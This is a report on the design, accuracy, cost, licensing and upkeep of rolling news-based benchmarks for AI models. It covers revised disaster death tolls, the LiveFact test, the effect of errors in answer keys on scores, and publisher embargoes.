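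### The newest count is the least settled

On August 10, 2026, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck Colombia. The official figures changed repeatedly over the next 12 days:

| Date | Who counted | Dead | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11 | National government | 181 | |
| August 11 | Regional authorities | At least 240 | |
| Before the August 15 revision | National disaster agency | 294 or 295 | 320 |
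| August 15, 6:30 p.m. | National disaster agency | 289 | 143 |
| August 18 | National disaster agency | 312 | 290 |
| August 22 | Forensic institute | 329 bodies received | 175 |

The first two counts come from El Universal's *160 cuerpos en Medicina Legal por el terremoto* (2026). El Universal's *UNGRD reduce cifra de víctimas mortales del terremoto* (2026) explains the drop on August 15. The disaster agency, UNGRD, was comparing its early figures with the records of other institutions, including the prosecutor's office. It cut the number of missing people by more than half, and three days later the figure had doubled again, according to Proceso Digital's *El Gobierno colombiano confirma 312 víctimas por el terremoto* (2026).

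The last row, from Jaramillo Palacio's *Un nuevo reporte de Medicina Legal actualiza la cifra de las víctimas* (2026), gives the number of bodies that the forensic institute had received, which may differ from the disaster agency's count of confirmed deaths. The size of the August 15 revision is also uncertain, because El Universal gives the earlier toll as 294, while Europa Press' *Las autoridades de Colombian rebajan a casi 290 los muertos* (2026) gives 295.

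Early reports are unreliable because reporters have to write before the records exist. Officials may count one person twice or list a survivor as missing, and comparing the lists takes days. Questions drafted on the day of publication are the least likely to have their answers in any model's training data, but they also rely on the least accurate figures.

The wording of a news report can help predict which of its facts will later be updated. *NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared successive versions of news articles and found that factual updates were more likely in sentences with statistics, future-tense verbs or events that commonly develop. For example, a report that a tsunami advisory is in force will soon be out of date, while the size of the earthquake is less likely to change. The paper's trained model predicted factual updates poorly overall, with an F1 score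 of about 25%, against 41% for people. But for the sentences it rated most likely to change, it was right 74% of the time. A drafting program could use a similar filter to avoid the least stable facts.

### LiveFact: when "unclear" is the right answer

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the correct answer depends on how much anyone could have known at the time. They collected 737 events from the "World" section of Google News in November 2025. For each event, they searched for related pages published up to three days before the headline date, up to the date itself and up to three days after it. This produced 25,064 pieces of evidence, or about 34 per event. To respect copyright, each piece contains only a page's title, outlet and publication time.

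OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, split almost equally among real, fake and ambiguous. The ambiguous claims contain something nobody could readily verify, such as a secret motive. The researchers reviewed every claim at least three times and replaced those they couldn't agree on.

LiveFact scores models in two ways. In classification mode, the correct label is always the final one, even when the model sees only the earliest evidence. In inference mode, the label is "Ambiguous" until the evidence is good enough for a person to decide. A true claim can therefore start as "Ambiguous" and become "Real" three days later. The table shows how the labels shift in inference mode, with the accuracy of two models and of a program that always answers "Ambiguous":

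| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous | Always "Ambiguous" | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 | 84.2% | 80.7% | 23.7% |
| Headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 | 36.4% | 76.3% | 66.9% |
| 3 days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 | 33.9% | 77.3% | 69.4% |

Given only the earliest evidence, Llama 3.3 usually labelled claims real or fake when nobody could have known, while GPT-5.2 mostly answered "Ambiguous". But none of the 18 models in the main comparison was more accurate than a program that always answers "Ambiguous", so accuracy alone is misleading here. Xu and colleagues also report Macro-F1, which gives the three labels equal weight. GPT-5.2 scored 64% on it, while the program would score about 30%, so GPT-5.2 correctly identified many of the claims that people could already settle.

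Xu and colleagues describe a model as aware of uncertainty if it does much better in inference mode than in classification mode on the earliest evidence. The small Llama 3.1 8B does best by that measure, with a gain of 38 points. But it got only 50% right with the latest evidence, so it may simply favour "Ambiguous" and have little ability to judge evidence.

LiveFact is a good model for rewarding justified uncertainty, but it is less informative about unreliable early reports. Its first slice ends three days before the headline, when many of the events hadn't happened yet. The number of ambiguous claims fell by only 109 between the headline date and three days later. The label counts don't show whether better information changed any claim from "Real" to "Fake", as happened with the Colombian figure of 294. Many corrections also appear after the evidence window closes.

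### "The agency said X" and "X"

A tester can make a question about a death toll safer by asking what someone reported, as with revised statistics and allegations in court. In August, "How many people did the Colombian earthquake kill?" had no settled answer. A tester could instead ask, "How many deaths had UNGRD confirmed as of 6:30 p.m. on August 15, 2026?" The answer is 289, and later bulletins can't change it.

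A question about the official death toll is safer and easy to mark, but we learn less about the world from the answer. A model that answers 289 gives the figure in a bulletin, and that figure was probably too low. *As Venezuelan morgues fill and the death toll slowly rises, questions remain* (Saltman, Soares and colleagues, 2026) reports that Venezuela's official toll a week after two earthquakes was at least 2,295, which struck many observers as remarkably low. A model that repeated every government's announcements would get full marks on a test made up of such questions.

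Official counts can also move in both directions. ABC News' *Pentagon lowers count of Iran war dead, sparking questions and outrage* (2026) found that on July 23 the Pentagon lowered the number of US troops killed in the Iran war in its public database. In October, the Pentagon raised its official count of troop deaths, according to Raw Story's *Pentagon quietly raises troop death toll* (2026). The July reduction means that either a record was wrong or the Pentagon changed which deaths it counted. A test question about the database's figure on a given day would still be valid, but someone who asks a chatbot how many soldiers died wants to know the actual number of deaths.

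One compromise is to ask for both the attributed figure and its status. A good answer about Colombia on August 15 would be that UNGRD had confirmed 289 deaths and was still checking its records. This takes more work to mark, but it gives credit for the part a reader most needs. Attributed figures still need to be checked against the original statement, because misquotation was the most common factual complaint in Maier's US survey.

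### What a wrong key does to a score

Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *e* the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key. The model gets a point in two cases. It can answer correctly on a question with a correct key, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *e*). Or it can answer wrongly on a question with a wrong key and happen to give the same wrong answer. If *m* is the probability that a wrong answer matches a wrong key, this second case has probability (1 − *a*)*em*. The expected score is therefore

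*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*em*

For a model with 95% true accuracy and an answer key with a 5% error rate, the first term is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the second is 0.05 × 0.05 × *m*, which is at most 0.0025. The model would therefore score between 90.25% and 90.5%, nearly five points too low. Even a perfect model would score only 95%. A 5% error rate is somewhat higher than the newspaper surveys suggest for a single detail, but drafting mistakes add to the reporters' errors.

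If errors in the answer key affected every model this way, they would do little harm to rankings. A real lead of two points would still show up as about 1.9. But the formula assumes that a model is no more likely to be wrong where the key is wrong, and that assumption fails when a model gets its answers from the same articles as the tester.

Suppose a test has 2,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 100 of them. Model A answers 95% of the questions correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. One of its five mistakes on the questions with wrong keys matches the key. Model B answers 93% of the questions with correct keys correctly. On the 100 with wrong keys, it repeats the article's error 80 times and gives the right answer 20 times.

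| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 1,900 sound questions | 1,805 | 1,767 |
| Correct on the 100 faulty questions | 95 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 95.0% | 89.4% |
| Matches the key on the faulty questions | 1 | 80 |
| Published score | 90.3% | 92.4% |

Model B scores two points higher although it is almost six points less accurate. Under these assumptions, a model that copies errors can outscore one that is up to about four points better on the sound questions. This matters in practice for search tests, where the top models are often closer than that. The top three chatbots on the BBC questions were within two points of each other.

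### Waiting, checking and rescoring

The simplest remedy is to wait before finalizing the answer key. This helps with figures that officials are still revising, though the Colombian count was still changing after 12 days. It catches very few ordinary mistakes, because newspapers in Maier's study corrected only 2% of flawed stories. If newspapers published their corrections as quickly as the European fact-checkers do, about three-quarters of those corrections would appear within a week, so waiting a week would expose about 1.4% of flawed stories.

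Waiting also makes the questions less fresh, but only if the tester holds back the questions as well as the answer key. It is better to run the models immediately, save their answers and mark them a month later. Each question needs an "as of" date, because a model that answered on August 15 couldn't have had access to the August 18 toll.

A second source catches far more errors if it is independent. Suppose two independent sources are each wrong 5% of the time, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in five. Both are right in 90.25% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 0.05%. If the tester drops the remaining 9.7%, where they disagree, the share of wrong answers in the key falls from 5% to about 0.06%. If half of the second sources were copied from the first, the share would fall only to 2.7%, because a copy always agrees with the original.

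Ten outlets that carry the same news agency report count as one source, because an error in the report can appear in all ten. Porlezza and colleagues cite research by Baerns, who found that about 90% of agency news was correct but that newspapers passed on the errors in the rest without correcting them. Copies can be easy to miss. The ABC article on the Pentagon's database also appears on a radio station's website, and Raw Story's article summarises reporting by *The Washington Post*. A tester should look for credits and shared wording, then count the people who saw the event or the record. Two reporters who attended the same council meeting are two sources for the vote, but if both took the cost of repairs from one press release, they count as one source for that figure.

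Waiting for independent confirmation takes time and limits which stories can be used, since it rules out exclusives and favours events that many outlets report. If a story is based on a public document, reading the document is usually quicker than waiting for another newsroom to confirm the story.

Correction feeds list a publisher's corrections as they appear. Using them doesn't make the test material less fresh, because the tester can apply the corrections after the test. However, they can catch only the small share of errors that publishers admit. Some notices are also hard for a program to use. *What happens when a mistake is made?*, a guide to journalism corrections, explains that Reuters leaves the original mistake out of its notices, while *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* include it. If a notice mentions only that a name was misspelled, the tester needs a saved copy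 of the earlier version to know which answer to change. Saved copies would also reveal silent edits, which Maier's article describes as a common way of handling online errors.

A tester who learns of an error can withdraw the question, or correct its key and rescore every model. Rescoring is better when the true answer is known, and withdrawal makes sense when nobody can establish it. In the 2,000-question example, withdrawing the 100 faulty questions would give Model A 95% and Model B 93%. Correcting them would give 95% and 89.4%, because Model B had copied mistakes on those questions. Either way, the tester has to keep every model's full answers and publish what changed. Testers should also check a random sample of keys themselves, since developers are more likely to report errors that lower their own model's score.

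### Whose events become questions

Even with an accurate answer key, a benchmark can misrepresent a model's accuracy, because its questions can only cover events that someone has reported. LiveFact draws mainly on English-language sources from global outlets, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss local forms of misinformation. LiveNewsBench starts from the events that Wikipedia's editors list. A high score on either is weak evidence of how well a model handles a provincial election in a country that few international reporters visit.

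Newspapers also rely heavily on government officials, who made up 37% of the sources in the US survey, compared with 19% for businesspeople and 12% for experts. Questions drawn from such stories will often be about what officials announced. The error rates come from the US and a few European countries, so a tester who adds Hindi or Swahili outlets has no comparable estimate of how often those outlets are wrong. Quotas for countries, languages and types of event help balance the mix of stories, but they can't add events that nobody covered.

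Fact-checks are even more selective, since they mostly cover doubtful claims, and their verdicts depend on judgement. Suppose a politician says that crime in a city has doubled when it rose by 90%. One organisation might rate this "mostly true" because crime rose sharply, and another "false" because the number is wrong. VERITAS converts these labels to a common scale, which resolves differences in vocabulary but not disagreements about how much exaggeration to allow.

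Brautović and colleagues counted corrections within each organisation, so their figures don't show how often two organisations disagree about the same claim. A tester could measure this on claims that at least two fact-checkers have examined independently, and then keep only those with matching verdicts. The resulting answer key would be more reliable, but it would over-represent widely shared claims, whose verdicts a model with web search would find most easily.

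## What would a continuing supply of fresh questions cost?

A model can draft a test question from a news article for a fraction of a cent. The expensive part is the labor of the reviewers who check questions and sources, the maintainers who keep the test running, and the reporters whose work the questions draw on. Most published cost figures cover only the model.

### What the published figures include

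Li and colleagues paid GPT-4.1's provider $4.21 for OKBench's 2,350 questions, or 0.18 cents each. Writing the questions cost $2.48 and checking them cost $1.73. Eight students checked samples and found that 66% of the questions were both clear and new. If that rate holds for the full set, a usable question costs less than 0.3 cents. The total leaves out the students' time, and the outlets that supplied the articles were not paid.

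LiveNewsBench costs far more per question, partly because GPT-5.1 reads several articles about each event and answers every question twice. Zhang and colleagues estimate $700 for a release with over 600 training questions, 170 validation questions and 340 test questions, or about 63 cents each. If only the 200 human-approved questions are usable, the cost is $3.50 each. The researchers don't say whether the estimate includes the reviewer's time, but the reviewer was one of them, so it probably doesn't.

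Rothermel and colleagues report that VERITAS costs about $660 per quarter for 1,000 claims, or 66 cents per claim. They also ran one of the scoring models on their own processors for about 116 hours per quarter. Assuming a processor rents for $2.50 an hour, this adds $290 if one processor ran for 116 hours, or $2,320 if all eight did. The total is then between 95 cents and $2.98 per claim.

Rejected drafts can also make up most of the cost. For *FinInteract* (2026), a test of ambiguous questions about company filings, only 11.3% of the passages that a model examined led to an accepted question. Each passage cost 3.5 cents on average, so each accepted question cost about 31 cents. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which tests models on images, produces an update of about 6,000 questions for around $30. In manual checks, 96% of its answers were correct, which implies roughly 240 wrong answers in each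 update.

Expert-written tests cost much more. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, cost $566,296 for 30 tasks in each of 44 occupations. The researchers have low to medium confidence in this estimate and think the true cost was probably higher.

| Test | Cost and size | Cost per item | Main costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
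| OKBench | $4.21 for 2,350 | $0.002 | Student checks, reporting |
| MMBench-Live | About $30 for 6,000 | $0.005 | Manual checks |
| FinInteract | $54 for 173 | $0.31 | Spot checks, computing to collect the filings |
| LiveNewsBench | $700 for about 1,110 | $0.63 | Reporting, probably the researcher's review |
| VERITAS | $660 for 1,000 | $0.66 | Processor time, the fact-checkers' work |
| GDPval (estimate) | $566,296 for 1,320 | $429 | Writing the tasks (the formula counts only reviews) |

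Unpaid work can be the largest cost missing from a reported total. *Event-Centric Human Value Understanding in News-Domain Texts* (2026) reports a total cost of about $5,600, including $2,500 for paid reviewers. But paid and volunteer reviewers together worked 455 hours, which would have cost about $15,900 at $35 an hour.

### A monthly budget for 500 questions

Reviewers' pay varies widely between projects. Students earned $7 an hour for checking questions in *MRMR* (2025), a test of searching text and images, and for drafting legal enquiries in *LexPilot* (2026). LexPilot's two reviewers, who had master's degrees in law, earned $15. *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $30 an hour, four times Korea's minimum wage, and *SATA-BENCH* (2025) paid at least $35. The budget below uses $35 an hour, because someone who can find an error in a US court file probably won't work for $7.

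The average time to check a question also varied, from just over one minute in LexPilot to about two in KoBLEX and four in MRMR. Nobody appears to have a good measure of how long it takes to trace a news story to its primary source, so the budget assumes half an hour.

| Item | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and automatic checks | $0.63 per question | LiveNewsBench |
| Review of one question | 4 minutes | MRMR |
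| Reviewers' pay | $35 an hour | SATA-BENCH |
| Questions rejected on review | 15% | LiveNewsBench |
| Check of one source | 30 minutes | Assumption |
| Questions dropped after the source check | 10% | Assumption |
| Upkeep of the programs | One day a week at $75 an hour | Assumption |

The cost of an accepted question is

(drafting + review) / (1 − rejection rate)

If the tester uses only automatic checks and accepts every question that passes them, the cost stays at $0.63. At LiveNewsBench's rate, about 75 of the 500 questions would break at least one drafting rule.

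If a person spends four minutes reviewing each question at $35 an hour, the review adds $2.33 per question. The cost per accepted question is then ($0.63 + $2.33) / 0.85, or $3.49.

For the third level, a checker also finds the primary source and compares it with the answer. Only questions that passed the first review go to this stage, so the formula applies again with $3.49 as the drafting cost, which gives ($3.49 + $17.50) / 0.90, or $23.32.

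| | Automatic only | Every question reviewed | Sources checked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions drafted | 500 | 588 | 654 |
| Hours of paid checking | 0 | 39 | 321 |
| Cost per accepted question | $0.63 | $3.49 | $23.32 |
| Cost of 500 questions | $315 | $1,743 | $11,659 |
| Upkeep | $2,600 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Total per month | $2,915 | $4,343 | $14,259 |
| Total per year | About $35,000 | About $52,000 | About $171,000 |

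The source check accounts for most of the money at the third level, and the time it takes is the least certain number. The 500 questions cost about $6,800 if the check takes 15 minutes and about $21,400 if it takes an hour. Doing the source check before the first review adds about $1,700 a month, because it then includes drafts that the first reviewer would reject.

Specialist subjects cost more. At the 55% rejection rate of the German legal questions, the cost at the second level would rise from $3.49 to $6.58, even if a lawyer worked as fast as the other reviewers for the same pay.

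The budget also leaves out the cost of running the models, which can be high when they search the web. Zhang and colleagues tested only six models on their full test set, to save money.

Even so, three years at the most careful level would cost about $513,000 and produce 18,000 questions with checked sources. That is less than the estimated cost of building GDPval once. A company that sells AI models could easily afford this, but a university group would need a grant.

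### Why testers reuse reporting

The original reporting costs far more than writing the questions. James Hamilton, an economist at Stanford University, estimated in his book *Democracy's Detectives* that the Raleigh *News & Observer* spent about $216,500 on a 2008 investigation of North Carolina's probation system. *Mother Jones* put the cost of its 2016 investigation of a private prison at roughly $350,000. If a tester paid for an investigation like the *News & Observer*'s and got 20 good questions from it, each would cost over $10,000.

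Fact-checks are cheaper. Full Fact reported that Facebook paid it $171,800 for the first half of 2019, when the charity published 96 fact-checks under the company's programme. That comes to about $1,800 each, although the fee may differ from what Full Fact spent on the work. At that price, the fact-checks behind one quarter of VERITAS would have cost about $1.8 million, compared with the $660 that Rothermel and colleagues spent turning them into test items.

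An ordinary local story might take one reporter a day and cost the paper $400 (again an assumption). Five hundred such stories a month would cost $200,000, 17 times as much as 500 questions with checked sources. Writing five questions about each story would cut the cost to $40,000, but a tester learns less from questions about the same story than from questions about separate ones.

A tester can therefore rarely afford to commission reporting. Reusing published stories is affordable because readers, advertisers and donors have already paid for them, but it makes the test depend on what newsrooms choose to cover and can keep funding. VERITAS already faces this risk because the number of fact-checks published with ClaimReview records grew until early 2025 and has fallen since.

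### Getting the records

US federal courts charge for documents through PACER, an online system. Under the fee schedule that took effect in 2020, a page costs 10 cents, with a cap of $3 for most documents, and the courts waive the bill for anyone who owes $30 or less in a quarter. Court opinions are free. In the invented Calder Freight case, a 40-page complaint would cost $3 and a two-page judgment at most 20 cents. Buying one document for each of 500 questions would add at most $1,500 a month.

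CourtListener offers free copies of many documents that PACER users have already bought and shared. An obscure new filing is less likely to be in a model's training data, but it is also less likely to have interested anyone enough to buy and share it, so the tester may have to pay for it.

Official measurements usually cost nothing. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi built their whole test from institutional sources that anyone can download without registering. But Open-Meteo, which supplied their weather and air-quality data, limits its free service to non-commercial use. US federal statistics are generally free of copyright, and the UK's Open Government Licence lets people reuse official data if they credit the source.

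News articles are harder to get. Pathirage and Srijomkwan used the free tier of a news service that supplies only truncated text, so their questions could not draw on the end of a long article. OKBench excludes paywalled outlets. LiveNewsBench downloads copies from services such as archive.today, which often saves paywalled articles without the publisher's permission. This is convenient for a research project but risky for a permanent one, since the service could close or lose access.

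Publishers have also become stricter about crawlers. A publisher can list the crawlers it wants to keep out in a file called robots.txt, but a crawler can ignore the file. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers and started a trial that lets publishers charge crawlers for each visit. Publishers can't easily distinguish a tester's program, which may need 20 articles a day, from one that collects training data. Testers will often need to ask for permission, and a test built only from outlets that allow crawlers will cover a narrower range of news.

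### Copyright covers the article but not the fact

In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that copyright protects the way an author expresses facts but not the facts themselves, however much work went into collecting them. Anyone may therefore ask how many hangers of the Mill Street footbridge were corroded and give the answer as 11. Republishing the *Courier*'s article alongside the question is different, because it copies the reporter's wording.

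US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Three rulings from 2025 give some guidance on AI. In February, a federal court in Delaware rejected the fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, where a company had used Westlaw's editorial summaries to build a competing legal search tool. In June, two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training models on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the judge in *Bartz* ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library of pirated copies.

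None of these cases was about a test, and later courts may rule differently. But they suggest that the legal risk depends on how a tester obtains an article and whether what the tester makes from it competes with the original. A private copy used to check answers is probably much safer than a public collection of full articles, which people could read instead of visiting the newspaper. A subscription contract can also forbid automated downloads that copyright law would allow.

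In the EU, a 2019 directive lets research organisations copy material for automated analysis if they have lawful access to it, and publishers can't opt out. Companies have a similar right, but publishers can opt out of that one. A university may therefore be able to collect articles that a commercial evaluator can't. The right doesn't extend to republishing the articles.

Test makers differ in how they share their data. OKBench distributes full articles on the assumption that research counts as fair use, and leaves its users responsible for complying with local law. VERITAS gives data only to eligible researchers who request it. LiveFact leaves out the text of the articles. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), a test with 15,992 claims in five languages, made the right to redistribute its data one of three main goals. A Stanford catalogue of test results lists 7,877 items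 for RealTime QA (Kasai and colleagues) but no identifiable licence for the data, so a company that wants to reuse those questions would have to ask for permission.

Some testers, including Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, release the program that collects the material but not the material. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* goes further by storing a program in place of each answer. This avoids redistributing anyone's work, but a later user may not get the same test if an agency has revised a figure or a newspaper has deleted a page. A checksum would reveal the change but couldn't restore the original.

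The best compromise for news is probably to publish the question, answer, link, date and checksum, and keep the full copy private. An outside auditor can then ask to see the copy if someone disputes an answer.

### When a publisher supplies the story early

The cleanest way to test a model on new facts is to ask it a question before the source is published, but this needs a publisher's help. The closest working example is Full Fact's test of chatbots on its own forthcoming fact-checks, which works smoothly because the same organisation produces the fact-checks and runs the test. In Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, journalists contributed their judgement but no unpublished reporting. They joined former officials and economists in defining what a good answer looks like, and Forum AI then adjusted its automatic judges until they agreed with the experts 86% of the time.

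If the *Harlow Bend Courier* agreed to send an evaluator five finished stories a week, a flat fee per story would be the safest form of payment. Paying more for questions that models get wrong would give the paper a reason to offer obscure or confusing details. At an illustrative $50 a story, 500 stories a month would cost $25,000. The whole test would cost more than twice as much as the version with checked sources, so an evaluator might buy early access to 50 stories and use public records for the rest.

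The agreement also needs an embargo, a promise to keep the story secret until a set time. Journalists already accept embargoes on scientific papers and official reports. The evaluator would run the models as soon as the *Courier*'s story arrives, then delete or lock the file until publication. An editor may change a number before publication, so the evaluator has to compare the published version with the early one and drop any question whose answer has changed.

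Stories that could move a share price should stay out of the scheme, because an evaluator with early access to them could leak them to traders. In the 1980s, R. Foster Winans, a *Wall Street Journal* columnist, gave stockbrokers advance details of his columns, and they traded on the information.

Storing files securely isn't enough to protect confidential sources, because a test question can also reveal who they are. In the footbridge example, the evaluator doesn't need the reporter's notes or the names of the two former employees. But a question about the exact wording of the warning that the manager ignored could still expose them if only a few people had seen it. An editor should therefore approve every question before it goes to a model on another company's servers.

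People named in public records also deserve some care. US federal courts make filers responsible for removing most of a Social Security number and replacing a child's name with initials, and filers can make mistakes. A court may also seal a record years later, after copies of the test have circulated. Rothermel and colleagues didn't anonymise the claims in VERITAS, because all of them came from public material, but they restrict access to it, partly because some of the original posts may since have disappeared. A tester can avoid most of these problems by asking about dates, sums and institutions, and by removing a question when someone named in it has a good reason to object.

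Money from AI developers creates a conflict of interest. From 2023 onwards, OpenAI signed licensing deals with publishers including the Associated Press, Axel Springer and News Corp, and *The New York Times* sued it in December 2023. A publisher paid by a developer may hesitate to supply stories that expose its model's errors, and one suing the developer may be too eager to supply them. Fact-checkers face the same problem because Meta, Facebook's owner, now makes AI models. An organisation that takes Meta's fees would have to disclose them before testing its models.

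A licence can also raise a chatbot's scores directly, by giving it better access to one publisher's articles. The evaluator can check for this by reporting results separately for each publisher. Suppose chatbot A leads chatbot B by 12 points on stories from a newspaper that has licensed its articles to A's developer, and by 3 points on all other stories. If the two sets of stories are otherwise similar, the extra 9 points probably come from access. That access helps people who use A to read the newspaper, but the extra points don't show that A is better at judging news.

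Disclosure alone wouldn't solve these conflicts. An evaluator should also use several publishers with different commercial interests, choose the questions itself and keep every developer out of the selection.

### How long rolling tests last

A rolling benchmark is only useful while someone keeps updating it, and several have stopped or slowed down within about two years. RealTime QA began testing models weekly on June 17, 2022, and *HalluLens* (2025) reports that regular updates ended in December 2023. Since the questions came from existing news quizzes, the cost of writing them can't have been the main problem.

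XFacta has an even shorter record. *XFacta*, published in August 2025, presented a semi-automatic system that "continuously updates" a set of social media claims. When Rothermel and colleagues checked in 2026, the latest change was more than eight months old, so the updates may have ended around the time of the announcement.

A benchmark can still be called "continuously updated" after the updates have stopped. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) uses the label for LiveCodeBench, a programming test whose public leaderboard had no problems from after April 2025. The researchers give their download date as "10/03/26", which could mean March or October, so the newest problems were at least ten months old by then.

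FreshQA has lasted longer. Vu and colleagues list 35 versions between February 26 and October 28, 2024, almost one a week, and thank five people for help with the updates. beamforai's *freshllms/freshqa*, an automatic profile of the project's code, later rated it "dying", with one contributor and no changes for five months. That is weak evidence that the updates stopped, because the questions and answers are in separate spreadsheets, which someone could update without changing the code.

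It is harder to tell whether other projects are still adding questions. LiveFact has posted monthly sets for January and February 2026, but that doesn't show whether later ones exist. LiveBench appeared in 2024, and *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) includes recent updates to its leaderboard, which covered 58 models, but a leaderboard can add models without adding questions. LiveBench's schedule is also unclear. The same paper describes monthly updates, while *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes weekly ones.

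The newest projects come with more specific promises. Zhang and colleagues commit to updating LiveNewsBench's human-approved questions for at least two years, "depending on community interest". Rothermel and colleagues promise to extend VERITAS until at least the end of 2028. The 11 updates after the first quarter of 2026 would cost about $7,300 in model fees at the current rate. The team is more likely to run short of time, or to lose the ClaimReview records the test depends on, than to run short of money.

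Maintaining a test also means repairing old questions. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) calls the backlog of defects "benchmark maintenance debt". The paper is about Terminal-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can complete tasks on a computer. Version 2.0 had gone through human review and automatic audits but still needed repairs, which led to version 2.1. The researchers combine users' reports with records of how agents attempted each task. AI agents sort the suspected defects, and people decide what to repair or retire. A news test could handle disputed answers in the same way, but somebody would have to make those decisions every month.

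If a test stops getting fresh questions, its scores can become worse predictors of how models would do on new ones. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* used models' LiveCodeBench scores from one month to predict their scores in a later month. With closely related models grouped together, the average error was about 8 percentage points when the older scores were one month old and about 19 when they were a year old. These figures come from programming problems, so they may not carry over to news.

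A funder should therefore pay for a maintainer's time and a named successor before paying for more questions. The funding agreement should also say when the test will end. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) lists reasons to retire a benchmark, including scores near the maximum, a high error rate in the answers and a task that no longer matters. A rolling benchmark also needs a rule for missed updates. If it misses two, for example, the maintainer should put the date of the newest question on the leaderboard and stop describing the test as live.
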